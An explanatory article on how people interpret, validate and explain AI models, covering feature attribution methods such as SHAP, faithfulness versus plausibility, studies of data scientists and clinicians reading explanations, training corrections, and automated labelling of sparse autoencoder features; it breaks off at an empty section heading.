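# How people interpret, validate and explain the behaviour of AI models

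## The people between a model and its users

AI models turn inputs into outputs using numerical settings that a computer has adjusted to fit data. Some are classical prediction models, such as a bank's model that takes an applicant's income and debts and returns a score. Others are language models, which take text and return text. No programmer writes the rule that either kind uses to get from input to output, and in a large model nobody can work out that rule simply by reading the settings.

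Engineers run tools that break a model's output into parts, specialists check whether the model's behaviour makes sense in their field, and staff pass reasons on to customers. Model behaviour means what a model outputs or does across inputs, including inputs nobody has tried yet. An explanation is any account of why a model produced an output, whether it comes from a tool, the model itself or a person (the explainer). An interpretation is what the recipient concludes from that account or from watching the model. Validation means checking, with evidence, that a model is fit for its intended use or that a claim about it holds for that use. All this work may give the people who depend on a model a more accurate understanding of it, or it may only make them more confident in the understanding they have, and they would find it hard to tell which had happened.

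### Who interprets a model, and when

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) sorts the people around a model into three roles, based on interviews with industry practitioners. Builders design, develop and test the model and connect it to the organisation's data. Breakers, such as physicians, credit analysts, product managers and auditors, know the field in which the model will be used and check that it behaves as it should. They often have no professional knowledge of machine learning. Consumers, such as bank representatives working with a loan model, use the results. One person can hold several roles.

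In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that the category "consumer" covers both doctors and patients, who need quite different explanations of the same output. Their stakeholders also include people who are affected by a decision and may want to contest it, such as a loan applicant who never uses the bank's model.

Interpretation starts at the design stage, before there is a model. The first question in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) is whether an AI component would bring any net benefit over existing arrangements. A bank can hardly answer that without people who know lending. Hong and colleagues found business analysts who helped choose the input variables (the data a model receives, such as income) for credit models. Some builders and auditors also wrote a joint document on what each variable meant and why its use posed no legal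 risk. *Transparent AI* (2025) points out that designers must also choose between a model that people can read directly and one that will need separate explanation tools.

During training, the people building a model do most of the interpreting. They want to know why it makes the predictions it does and which of several versions to keep. *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) describes researchers who use visual tools to trace an unwanted pattern in a language model, such as a link between "he" and doctors or "she" and nurses, to the component responsible for it.

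The breakers help to draw up test cases for which the right behaviour is known. How much a test proves depends on its data, and Biecek and Samek (2025) rank tests on that basis in *Model Science*. For a loan model, the weakest test reuses the applications that trained it. A stronger test uses applications that the builders set aside at random from the same pool. An even stronger test uses applications from a later year or another region, as audit teams in financial institutions do for credit scoring. At the next level, testers try to fool the model as a customer might, by misstating an entry, and at the highest level they do so with full access to its internals. According to Biecek and Samek, few models reach that level.

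When a model is released, the people who know how it works hand it over to people who know its intended use. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that engineers may provide a ranked list of influential variables and think they have given a clear rationale. Decision-makers then try to use the list to answer causal questions, such as how the prediction would change if they intervened on a variable, which a ranking cannot answer. This account is based on the authors' experience of projects, not on a count of misreadings, but the loan example below shows how easily the mistake arises.

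Once the model is in use, the bank's representatives have to justify refusals, and they also want reasons they can act on, because they would like to grant more loans. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must by law send a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that both the wording and the purpose of the rules require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

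Monitoring often begins when an output differs from what a user expected. Somebody must then work out whether the model made a mistake or the user disagrees with it. The fault may also lie in the data pipeline that feeds the model, and practitioners told Hong and colleagues that finding the source is laborious. The people who do this work may not be experts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of one technology company but none of its clients. They heard of one client where responsibility for a deployed model had shifted to an IT operations team with little experience of AI.

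### What they have to go on

An attribution is a score for how much each input variable, word or image region contributed to one output. SHAP and LIME are widely used tools for producing these scores, and Grad-CAM produces them for image regions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution depends on a reference point, so someone has to decide what to compare the input with.

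A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have got it approved. The same refusal can have several such explanations, and the one with the smallest change is not always the most useful.

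An internal feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that seems to represent a concept. Researchers often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active parts. The directions are unlabelled, so someone has to study the inputs that activate each one and propose a name.

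Reasoning text, also known as chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Readers cannot tell from this text alone whether it matches the computation that led to the answer. It looks like a record of that computation, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text.

### A loan refusal, worked through

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone at 0.50 or above. One applicant, in this invented case, scores 0.40. An attribution tool starts from a base score of 0.50 and reports that income added 0.15, card use (the share of the credit limit in use) subtracted 0.20 and a short credit history subtracted 0.05. The general formula is

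output = base + sum of contributions

and here it gives 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.40.

The base is the model's average output over a reference group of applicants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines the contributions by starting from the base, with nothing known about the applicant, and revealing the input variables one at a time. Each variable is credited with the change in the expected score when its value is revealed. Since the order can matter, SHAP averages these changes over all possible orders, such as the six orders of three variables. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many variables, so practical tools approximate it.

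It is tempting to conclude that the applicant should use the card less and apply again. For one kind of model that is sound advice. If the model is linear, meaning that each variable has a fixed weight, and the variables are independent of each other, Lundberg and Lee show that

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value).

If the applicant uses 80% of their card limit, the average is 40% and the weight is −0.5, the contribution is −0.5 × (0.80 − 0.40) = −0.20, as in the example. Each ten-percentage-point cut in card use would add 0.05 to the score, and at 60% the applicant would reach 0.50 and get the loan.

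A model with a threshold could instead add 0.20 to the score of anyone who uses 30% of the limit or less and subtract 0.20 from everyone else. If half of the reference group falls on each side, the average effect is zero and the base stays at 0.50. The applicant's card use again contributes −0.20, so the attributions are identical to those of the linear model. But an applicant who cut card use from 80% to 60%, or even to 35%, would still score 0.40 and be refused again.

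Presenting the attributions better would not fix this, because they do not contain the needed information. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between output and base and which treat each variable separately when the model does. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of such a method cannot be sure of beating random guessing about whether raising a variable raises or lowers the output. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that a typical attribution misleads, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. A contribution close to zero also does not, in general, mean that a variable has no effect. The paper cites a clinical-trial analysis that took such values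 as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

Even the sign of a feature's contribution can depend on the other people in the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model with output x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, x₂² averages 13 and the contribution of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the contribution is 28 − 16 = +12. In both cases the model and the person are the same, and a small increase in x₂ would lower the output.

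Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model again with the variable changed, many times if necessary, and looking at the results. For the refused applicant, the bank would enter card use of 70%, 60%, 50% and so on and record where the score crosses 0.50. This gives a counterfactual explanation, but the altered applicant may not be a possible person. *CARE* (2021) gives the example of a counterfactual that raises someone's education from a bachelor's to a master's degree without making them any older. Similarly, paying down a card may reduce a savings balance that the model also uses. People also cannot change some variables. A data scientist told Dhanorkar and colleagues that clients ask what use it is to learn that such a variable mattered, and mentioned the number of dependants on a loan application.

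The list covers only one applicant, so it also doesn't show that card use matters most for everyone. Under the linear model above, card use contributes zero for a person who uses exactly 40% of their limit, and the bank might refuse that person because of income alone. To learn what drives the model's scores in general, the bank would have to examine many applicants.

The variable with the largest contribution to a person's output is also not always the one to which that output is most sensitive. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the three variables are independent, average zero and all equal 1 in the case being explained. The output is 3 and each variable gets a contribution of 1, but a small change in x₂ or x₃ moves the output twice as far as the same change in x₁.

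### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish strictly between the two, because an explanation can have either quality without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

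Asking people whether an explanation is good measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. They can judge only whether it fits their own idea of how the task should be done. The same problem affects a common scoring method, in which researchers compare an attribution with the words or image regions that people marked as important. Biecek and Samek cite the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful heat map for that model would highlight the snow, so it would score badly against human markings of the animal.

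Language models widen the gap between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness, or at least make it easier to overlook. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that training on vast amounts of human writing rewards human-like answers. Human-like explanations are plausible, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent, coherent explanations can still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

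Some evidence suggests that the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them on two datasets, with the language model GPT-4o judging plausibility, but urges caution because the sample was small. The comparison was also between models, and larger ones tended to do better, so it offers little help in deciding whether to believe a single convincing explanation.

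Faithfulness can be tested without human opinion, but different tests can disagree. For a model that classifies text, one test deletes the words that the explanation names and checks whether the model's confidence falls (comprehensiveness). Another keeps only those words and checks whether the confidence holds (sufficiency). Suppose either of two phrases in a complaint is enough to produce the label "angry". An explanation that names one of them passes the sufficiency test, but deleting that phrase changes little because the other remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the output, can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They argue that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves choices open, not that it is meaningless, and that whoever runs the evaluation has to justify those choices for the setting,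 such as a loan notice or a diagnosis.

### How researchers measure understanding

Whether an explanation helped anyone depends on the recipient, so it needs a different kind of test from faithfulness, which depends only on the explanation and the model.

The easiest method is self-report, in which researchers ask people how well they understand the model or how satisfied they are with the explanation. The answers matter for adoption, since people tend not to use tools that baffle them. But self-reports can't distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding. The applicant who saw the linear model's attributions and the one who saw the threshold model's would probably both report that they now know what to do, and one of them would be wrong.

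Researchers can instead show people explanations from two models and ask which model is better. This would expose the snow classifier's flaw if the other model relied on the animals. But people may also favour the model whose explanations look more sensible, and Biecek and Samek note that developers can manipulate explanations to hide biased reasoning. People would also choose correctly half the time by guessing, and a correct choice does not show that they could predict what either model will do.

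In error-spotting tests, participants see outputs with explanations and decide which to accept. This looks closer to what users need, because the harm often comes from over-reliance, or accepting wrong outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg show how this measure can mislead. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would catch more errors, even though every highlight is wrong about what the model used.

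Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's outputs. It comes closest to what Hong and colleagues describe as the usual aim of interpretability, which is for the user's mental model to match the system's behaviour. Participants study explanations and then predict the model's outputs on new inputs, because an explanation can reveal the output for the input it describes, as contributions that sum to 0.40 do for an applicant. Researchers also need a comparison group that saw no explanation, since people can predict from common sense that a model will approve a rich applicant with no debts. Participants can also predict correctly and still be wrong about the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg call it an assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason alike. The results also depend heavily on which inputs the researchers choose. Someone who wrongly believes that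 the threshold model is linear will predict its decision correctly for the original applicant with card use at 70% or 20%, but incorrectly at 50%.

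## How data scientists and domain experts read explanation tools

Data scientists and domain experts are usually the first to read an explanation tool's output. Data scientists know how models work, while domain experts, such as doctors and credit analysts, know the field where the model is used. Both want to find out whether the model has learned something wrong, but they tend to miss different mistakes.

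### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find common problems in their work. They asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they often faced, and built those problems into an exercise. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists each received the data, a trained model, one explanation tool, a printed tutorial and ten questions, six of which were about the built-in problems.

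Six participants used a generalised additive model, which people can read directly. It gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

score = base + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Each curve depends on only one variable, so the age curve shows how each age affects the model's prediction. The other five participants used SHAP charts of a more complex model with about the same accuracy.

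| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant variables | Included education twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
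| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model from explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The first four rows show faults that the researchers planted in the data. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice one and did so 11 times, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants did much better on the last two problems, which they could recognise from general experience without reading the charts closely.

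The age fault shows how a correct chart can fail to help. The researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model learned that being 38 makes a high income more likely, and the chart accurately showed a spike there. A careful reader would have wondered why 38 should differ from 37 or 39 and gone back to the data. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the data, found that they agreed with the SHAP chart and reported the highest possible confidence. But the averages and the chart both came from the same corrupted data, so their agreement was not evidence that the data were sound.

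Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but supposed that the tool showed them for a reason. Two others, by contrast, made little use of their tool. One of them noticed that the charts' axes had different scales. Many participants missed this and misjudged how much each variable had contributed to individual predictions.

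Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared to matter most. People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, but they did not rate the explanations as less reasonable, and they were just as willing to deploy the model. One said the scrambled charts made "actual sense" because education, full-time work, marriage and race all pointed to a high income. A participant who saw the real charts said widowed people would earn more because they were more likely to inherit assets. People can easily invent such a story for almost any ranking, so having one is little reason to trust the model.

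Few participants could say what the charts showed. Each type of chart had an axis that showed a variable's contribution as a score. Only 5.6% described this axis accurately for explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two types. About half did not understand the charts at all, and many of them mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

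Even so, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. Kaur and colleagues do not report how many people both misread a chart and trusted the model. The closest evidence is an unplanned statistical analysis, in which people who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings, as did people with more machine-learning experience. More confident participants also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.49, so differences in accuracy account for about a quarter of the differences in confidence.

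Users of the additive model read their charts more accurately than users of SHAP and found the task less demanding. That supports choosing a directly readable model when it performs as well as the alternative. But the study had no group that worked without a tool, so it cannot show whether the charts made the faults easier or harder to find. It does show that a tool and a tutorial were not enough to ensure that even professional model builders found them.

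### Choosing between tools that disagree

Each of these participants had one tool, but in their daily work data scientists can run several on the same prediction and may get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about such conflicts and then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of the most important variables that two methods have in common. Stricter versions also require a variable to have the same rank or the same sign in both.

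Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. In the loan model with a threshold, card use changes the score only if it crosses 30% of the limit. Suppose income and length of credit history have fixed weights. For the refused applicant, SHAP ranks card use first, income second and credit history third. A gradient method measures how much the output moves when a variable changes very slightly. It gives card use zero, because the applicant would get the same score at 79% as at 80%. Its top two variables are therefore income and credit history, while SHAP's are card use and income. The two lists share one of their two variables, so their agreement is 0.5.

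SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, while the gradient method compares them with someone almost identical. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the results, so its explanation also depends on how much the copies differ from the original. A data scientist who knows which comparison the bank needs can choose a method accordingly. If the applicant wants to know what to change, the data scientist can rerun the model with different card use.

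Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, asked which one they would rely on, and found no sign of an established way to choose. People often chose the method they already favoured, because they thought it had a better theory behind it or suited the kind of data, and some chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when looking for a fault. Someone who expects income to matter most can try several methods until one agrees, and will then feel that the tool has confirmed the expectation.

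Clinicians may not mind when explanation methods disagree. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. They showed the clinicians a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind the warning. For one patient, only one of the methods included the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. The clinicians were not greatly concerned as long as the warning was right, because they would examine the patient anyway. Some pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same medical conclusion.

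That attitude is sensible when a warning sends a doctor to examine the patient, since the examination will provide better evidence than the explanation. But the researchers showed only correct predictions, whereas a clinician who receives a real warning does not yet know whether it is correct and may use the explanation to help decide. One senior doctor preferred one of the methods because it fitted their existing beliefs, a habit that Krishna and colleagues also found among data scientists.

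### A rule that doctors recognised as dangerous

Prior knowledge can also expose a fault that a data scientist would miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known example, from a project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model produced rules that people could read, and according to one of them, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

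Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. This was because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. The model had therefore learned their risk of death with intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide who should go home, it would have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

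The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern from the same data, and they could not see what else it might have learned. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar patterns for other conditions that would get a patient treated promptly, but an expert could now see the asthma term and change it. These models were about as accurate as the best models that people could not read, so in this case the hospital would have lost little accuracy by choosing one.

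The doctors could read the whole rule, which applied to every patient and clearly contradicted medical knowledge. They also knew how hospitals treat people with asthma, so they could work out where the pattern came from. A doctor who looked at an attribution for one patient would have had a harder task, because asthma might appear as one small contribution among dozens.

### How clinicians use explanations beside their own judgement

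Recent clinical tools often give doctors much less to inspect than a complete rule. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian team building a tool to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder. The model takes a three-minute video of an infant and returns a risk between 0 and 100%. Specially trained clinicians judge the same risk by watching how the infant moves, but they usually can't diagnose the disorder confidently until the child is one to two years old.

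The developers assumed that clinicians would want attributions from tools such as SHAP or Grad-CAM, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they wanted. The team therefore showed three clinicians the model's predictions for real patients without explanation and waited for questions. To limit the effect on the infants' care, it revealed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

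The model predicted a risk of 1% for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed with little comment. It also predicted 1% for the second, but this time the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs, and one of them asked whether she could see what the prediction was based on. The developers had also watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same thing. The developers then built a graph that shows the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of a video, so that a clinician can find a peak and rewatch that part.

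The third infant had an overall risk of 8%, with higher values near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little on its own. They assumed the model had detected the fist. But the graph showed only when the predicted risk rose, and the model may have reacted to the fist, another movement or something else in the recording. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such a graph can create an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians believe that the model reasons as they do and give its predictions too much weight.

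The clearest disagreement was over the eighth infant. The model predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians considered the risk low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one of them said. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

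A good second opinion should have this effect, but the clinician's reaction also worried the researchers, because someone who assumes she has missed something may not ask whether the model is wrong. The study examined trust rather than accuracy, so it does not establish whether the clinician or the model was right about this child. It was also small, with nine infants and three clinicians, and two of its authors had taken part in the project as informants.

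One HIV clinician's interest in explanations also depended on whether they disagreed with the prediction. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff members in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that HIV treatment will stop controlling the virus, with explanations from LIME. The clinician said they might open the explanation if the prediction clashed with their own feeling about a patient, but probably would not if the two matched. The patients were hypothetical and the model was not running, so the clinician was predicting their own behaviour. Rahman and colleagues likewise conclude that senior clinicians may turn to explanations mainly when a prediction differs from what they expect.

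Other participants in the HIV study wanted to use the explanations to plan care. One said that if a tool attributed 15 percentage points of a patient's risk to homelessness, a social worker could try to find the patient housing. The participants had good reasons to think housing matters. For example, patients without a home may have nowhere to receive their medicines. But an attribution does not show how far the risk would fall if the patient found a home, just as the refused applicant's chart did not show what would happen if they used their card less. A clinician who ranks interventions by the size of the attributions could put the most effort into the wrong one.

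### Errors that look sensible

A clinician who opens explanations only after disagreeing with the model saves time and looks closely at cases in which one of them must be wrong, but doesn't examine cases in which both make the same mistake. Suppose a clinician and a model each make 10 errors in yes-or-no decisions about 100 patients. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about one error and disagree on about 18 patients, so the clinician will examine almost every case in which either was wrong. But a model that learned from the decisions of similar clinicians may make many of the same errors. If they share eight errors, they will disagree on only four patients, and the clinician won't examine the eight shared errors.

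The check also misses predictions that are correct for the wrong reason, which may fail when circumstances change. Even a clinician who opens every explanation and compares it with medical knowledge will find only what conflicts with that knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because it pointed in the wrong direction. If a model gives weight to a medically relevant variable for a bad reason, its explanation will look much like a sound model's.

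*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that experts accept a model's wrong predictions even when they are shown explanations. Ten Italian clinicians each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases. Each case came with a prediction of whether the patient needed hospital treatment and three kinds of explanation, including SHAP. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Across the 100 judgements, even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

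The clinicians did not reliably spot the wrong predictions, but the study does not show that they would have spotted more without the explanations. No group saw the predictions without explanations, and the researchers did not record what the clinicians thought before seeing the AI's answer. The wrong predictions always came after five correct ones, and interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that the cases with wrong predictions were harder. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, so a clinician who accepted it was not necessarily making a medical mistake.

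Explanations may help doctors on average and still lead them to rely on the model too much. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of an expert group, convened by the UK's medicines regulator, that considered a pilot study of clinicians making diagnoses. Trust and diagnostic accuracy both rose overall when clinicians saw explanations of individual predictions, but the group was concerned about over-reliance. Both effects can occur together because a doctor who follows a good model more often will get more cases right overall but also accept more of its errors.

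An explanation can match medical knowledge without revealing a flaw in the model, as happens in research on chronic kidney disease. Doctors diagnose the disease partly from creatinine, a substance in the blood that the kidneys normally remove. Many models use creatinine as an input to predict whether the patient has the disease at the same moment. An attribution that ranks creatinine first will make sense to any kidney specialist. However, the model may just be recovering the diagnosis from a measurement that doctors used to make it, so its accuracy is not evidence that it could warn a healthy person years in advance.

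Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of AI models for the disease. In 122 of them, the model identified a patient's current condition, and only 46 studies clearly included a prediction of the future. The reviewers also note that explanations of models for current disease often highlighted variables, such as creatinine, that doctors already associate with it. To notice that a model is identifying existing disease rather than predicting it, a specialist would have to check when each measurement was taken, which an attribution does not show.

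Only sixteen of the studies used an explicit method for explaining or interpreting the model, and seven of those used SHAP, alone or with LIME. None had comprehensively tested the explanations with clinicians, for example by finding out whether clinicians understood them or made better decisions with them. Two other studies compared a model's performance with that of clinicians or with expert judgement, but neither used an explicit explanation method. The reviewers searched only one database, so they may have missed relevant work. Still, their results give no reason to assume that doctors have checked a model's reasoning when a medical paper includes a SHAP chart.

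### Training a model on an expert's correction

When an expert does find a fault, someone still has to correct the model. With an additive model, the expert can change the curve for one variable directly. A neural network has no separate term for asthma that anyone could edit, so developers have to build the correction into training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed an influential way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. During training, a computer adjusts the model's settings to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Their loss has three parts:

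loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ
  + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)²
  + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the patients, k the possible outcomes (such as death or survival) and j the input variables. The first line penalises the model for giving the actual outcome a low probability. The model gives outcome k the probability pₙₖ, and yₙₖ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A patient adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1.

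The second line contains the expert's correction. The expert sets Aₙⱼ to 1 if variable j should not affect the prediction for patient n, and leaves it at 0 otherwise. The symbol ∂/∂xₙⱼ stands for the gradient, or how fast the quantity after the symbol changes when xₙⱼ changes slightly. The second line therefore penalizes the model if its probabilities respond to a variable the expert marked. Squaring the gradient makes the penalty the same whether the variable pushes the risk up or down.

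The third line penalizes large values of the model's settings θᵢ, which is a standard way to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third lines. Ross and colleagues suggest choosing λ₁ so that the penalties for wrong reasons and wrong answers are similar in size.

In a simple case with two outcomes, a model adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability of death p using the standard logistic curve. If the expert marks asthma, the gradient in the second line works out as

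(1 − 2p) × weight of asthma.

For a patient with p = 0.1 and a weight of −1, the squared gradient is (0.8 × −1)² = 0.64. With a weight of −0.1, it is 0.0064, so training pushes the weight towards zero. A weakness of the formula is that the penalty is zero at p = 0.5 whatever the weight, so it has no effect for patients when the model rates both outcomes as equally likely.

A successful correction would make the model ignore asthma, but the doctors had said that asthma raises the risk. The data cannot show by how much, because the patients with asthma received intensive care. The model could also relearn the old pattern from a related variable, such as a prescription for an inhaler, unless the expert marked that variable too. An expert who edits an additive model can raise the risk for asthma directly, but has to use medical judgement to decide by how much.

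Ross and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits, adding a grey square to a corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network relied on the squares and did badly in the test, while a network trained with the corners marked as irrelevant learned to read the digits. For cases where no expert has marked anything, the researchers also proposed training a series of models, each penalised for using the inputs that earlier ones relied on. An expert can then choose the model whose reasons make the most sense, although this again favours reasons that look sensible.

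Later tests confirmed that the method works when people can point to the misleading inputs. *Interpretations Are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with grey squares and found that the penalty raised accuracy from about 60% to 99%. The paper also reports a harder version, in which each digit had its own colour during training and the colours were reversed for testing. Every pixel of a digit then carries both the misleading colour and part of the shape that the model needs, so there is no separate region to mark. The penalty from Ross and colleagues left accuracy near zero, and the paper's new method reached only about 31%.

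In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues examined whether a better explanation means a better model. They used images, including medical scans, on which people had outlined the relevant region, and trained models to ignore the rest. This often improved accuracy on test images that differed from the training images. But the models whose attributions moved furthest into the outlined region did not reliably improve the most. A developer therefore cannot show an expert that a model is now sound just by presenting a corrected heat map.

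Testing the model on cases where the misleading pattern no longer holds gives more convincing evidence. Ross and colleagues did this with random grey squares. The equivalent test for pneumonia patients with asthma would need records of patients who did not receive intensive care, and no hospital could ethically withhold that care to produce them.

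## How people name the features inside a model

Unlike a loan model's input variables, which people choose and name, a language model's internal features have only numbers until someone gives each one a label, such as "mentions of coffee". Other people, including investigators who search a model for planted behaviours, then rely on these labels and may never see the texts they were based on.

There are too many features for people to label them all by hand. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features each on one layer of a small language model. Anthropic, an AI company, has trained one with about 34 million features, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Language models now write most labels, using a procedure that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023.

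### Writing a label and scoring it

Jin and colleagues print the instructions they used to name features. They ran the model on about two million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 of the activating passages, with the activating words marked, and asked for a label of at most 30 words that was neither too specific nor too broad. In one example, the marked words included "round" (describing a bowl), "circular" (features on the Moon) and "cylindrical" (a tube). The label was "words describing round or circular shapes", followed by a list of such words.

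Another language model then read the label and 15 new, unmarked texts, and predicted which ones would activate the feature. The label's score is the share of these predictions that are correct. One of the new texts in the example mentions "the eleventh round" of a sports series. A model that follows the label will leave this text out, because that kind of round is not a shape. If the feature responds to the word "round" in any sense, the prediction is wrong and the label's score falls.

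OpenAI's original version is more demanding. The judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the texts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

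Suppose the feature's activations on the words "a small round wooden table" are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. A judge given the label "round shapes" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both sets average 2, and their correlation is 60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97. A judge given the label "furniture" predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 and scores −0.32. Doubling all the predictions, or adding 5 to each, wouldn't change either score, so the judge has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

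### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

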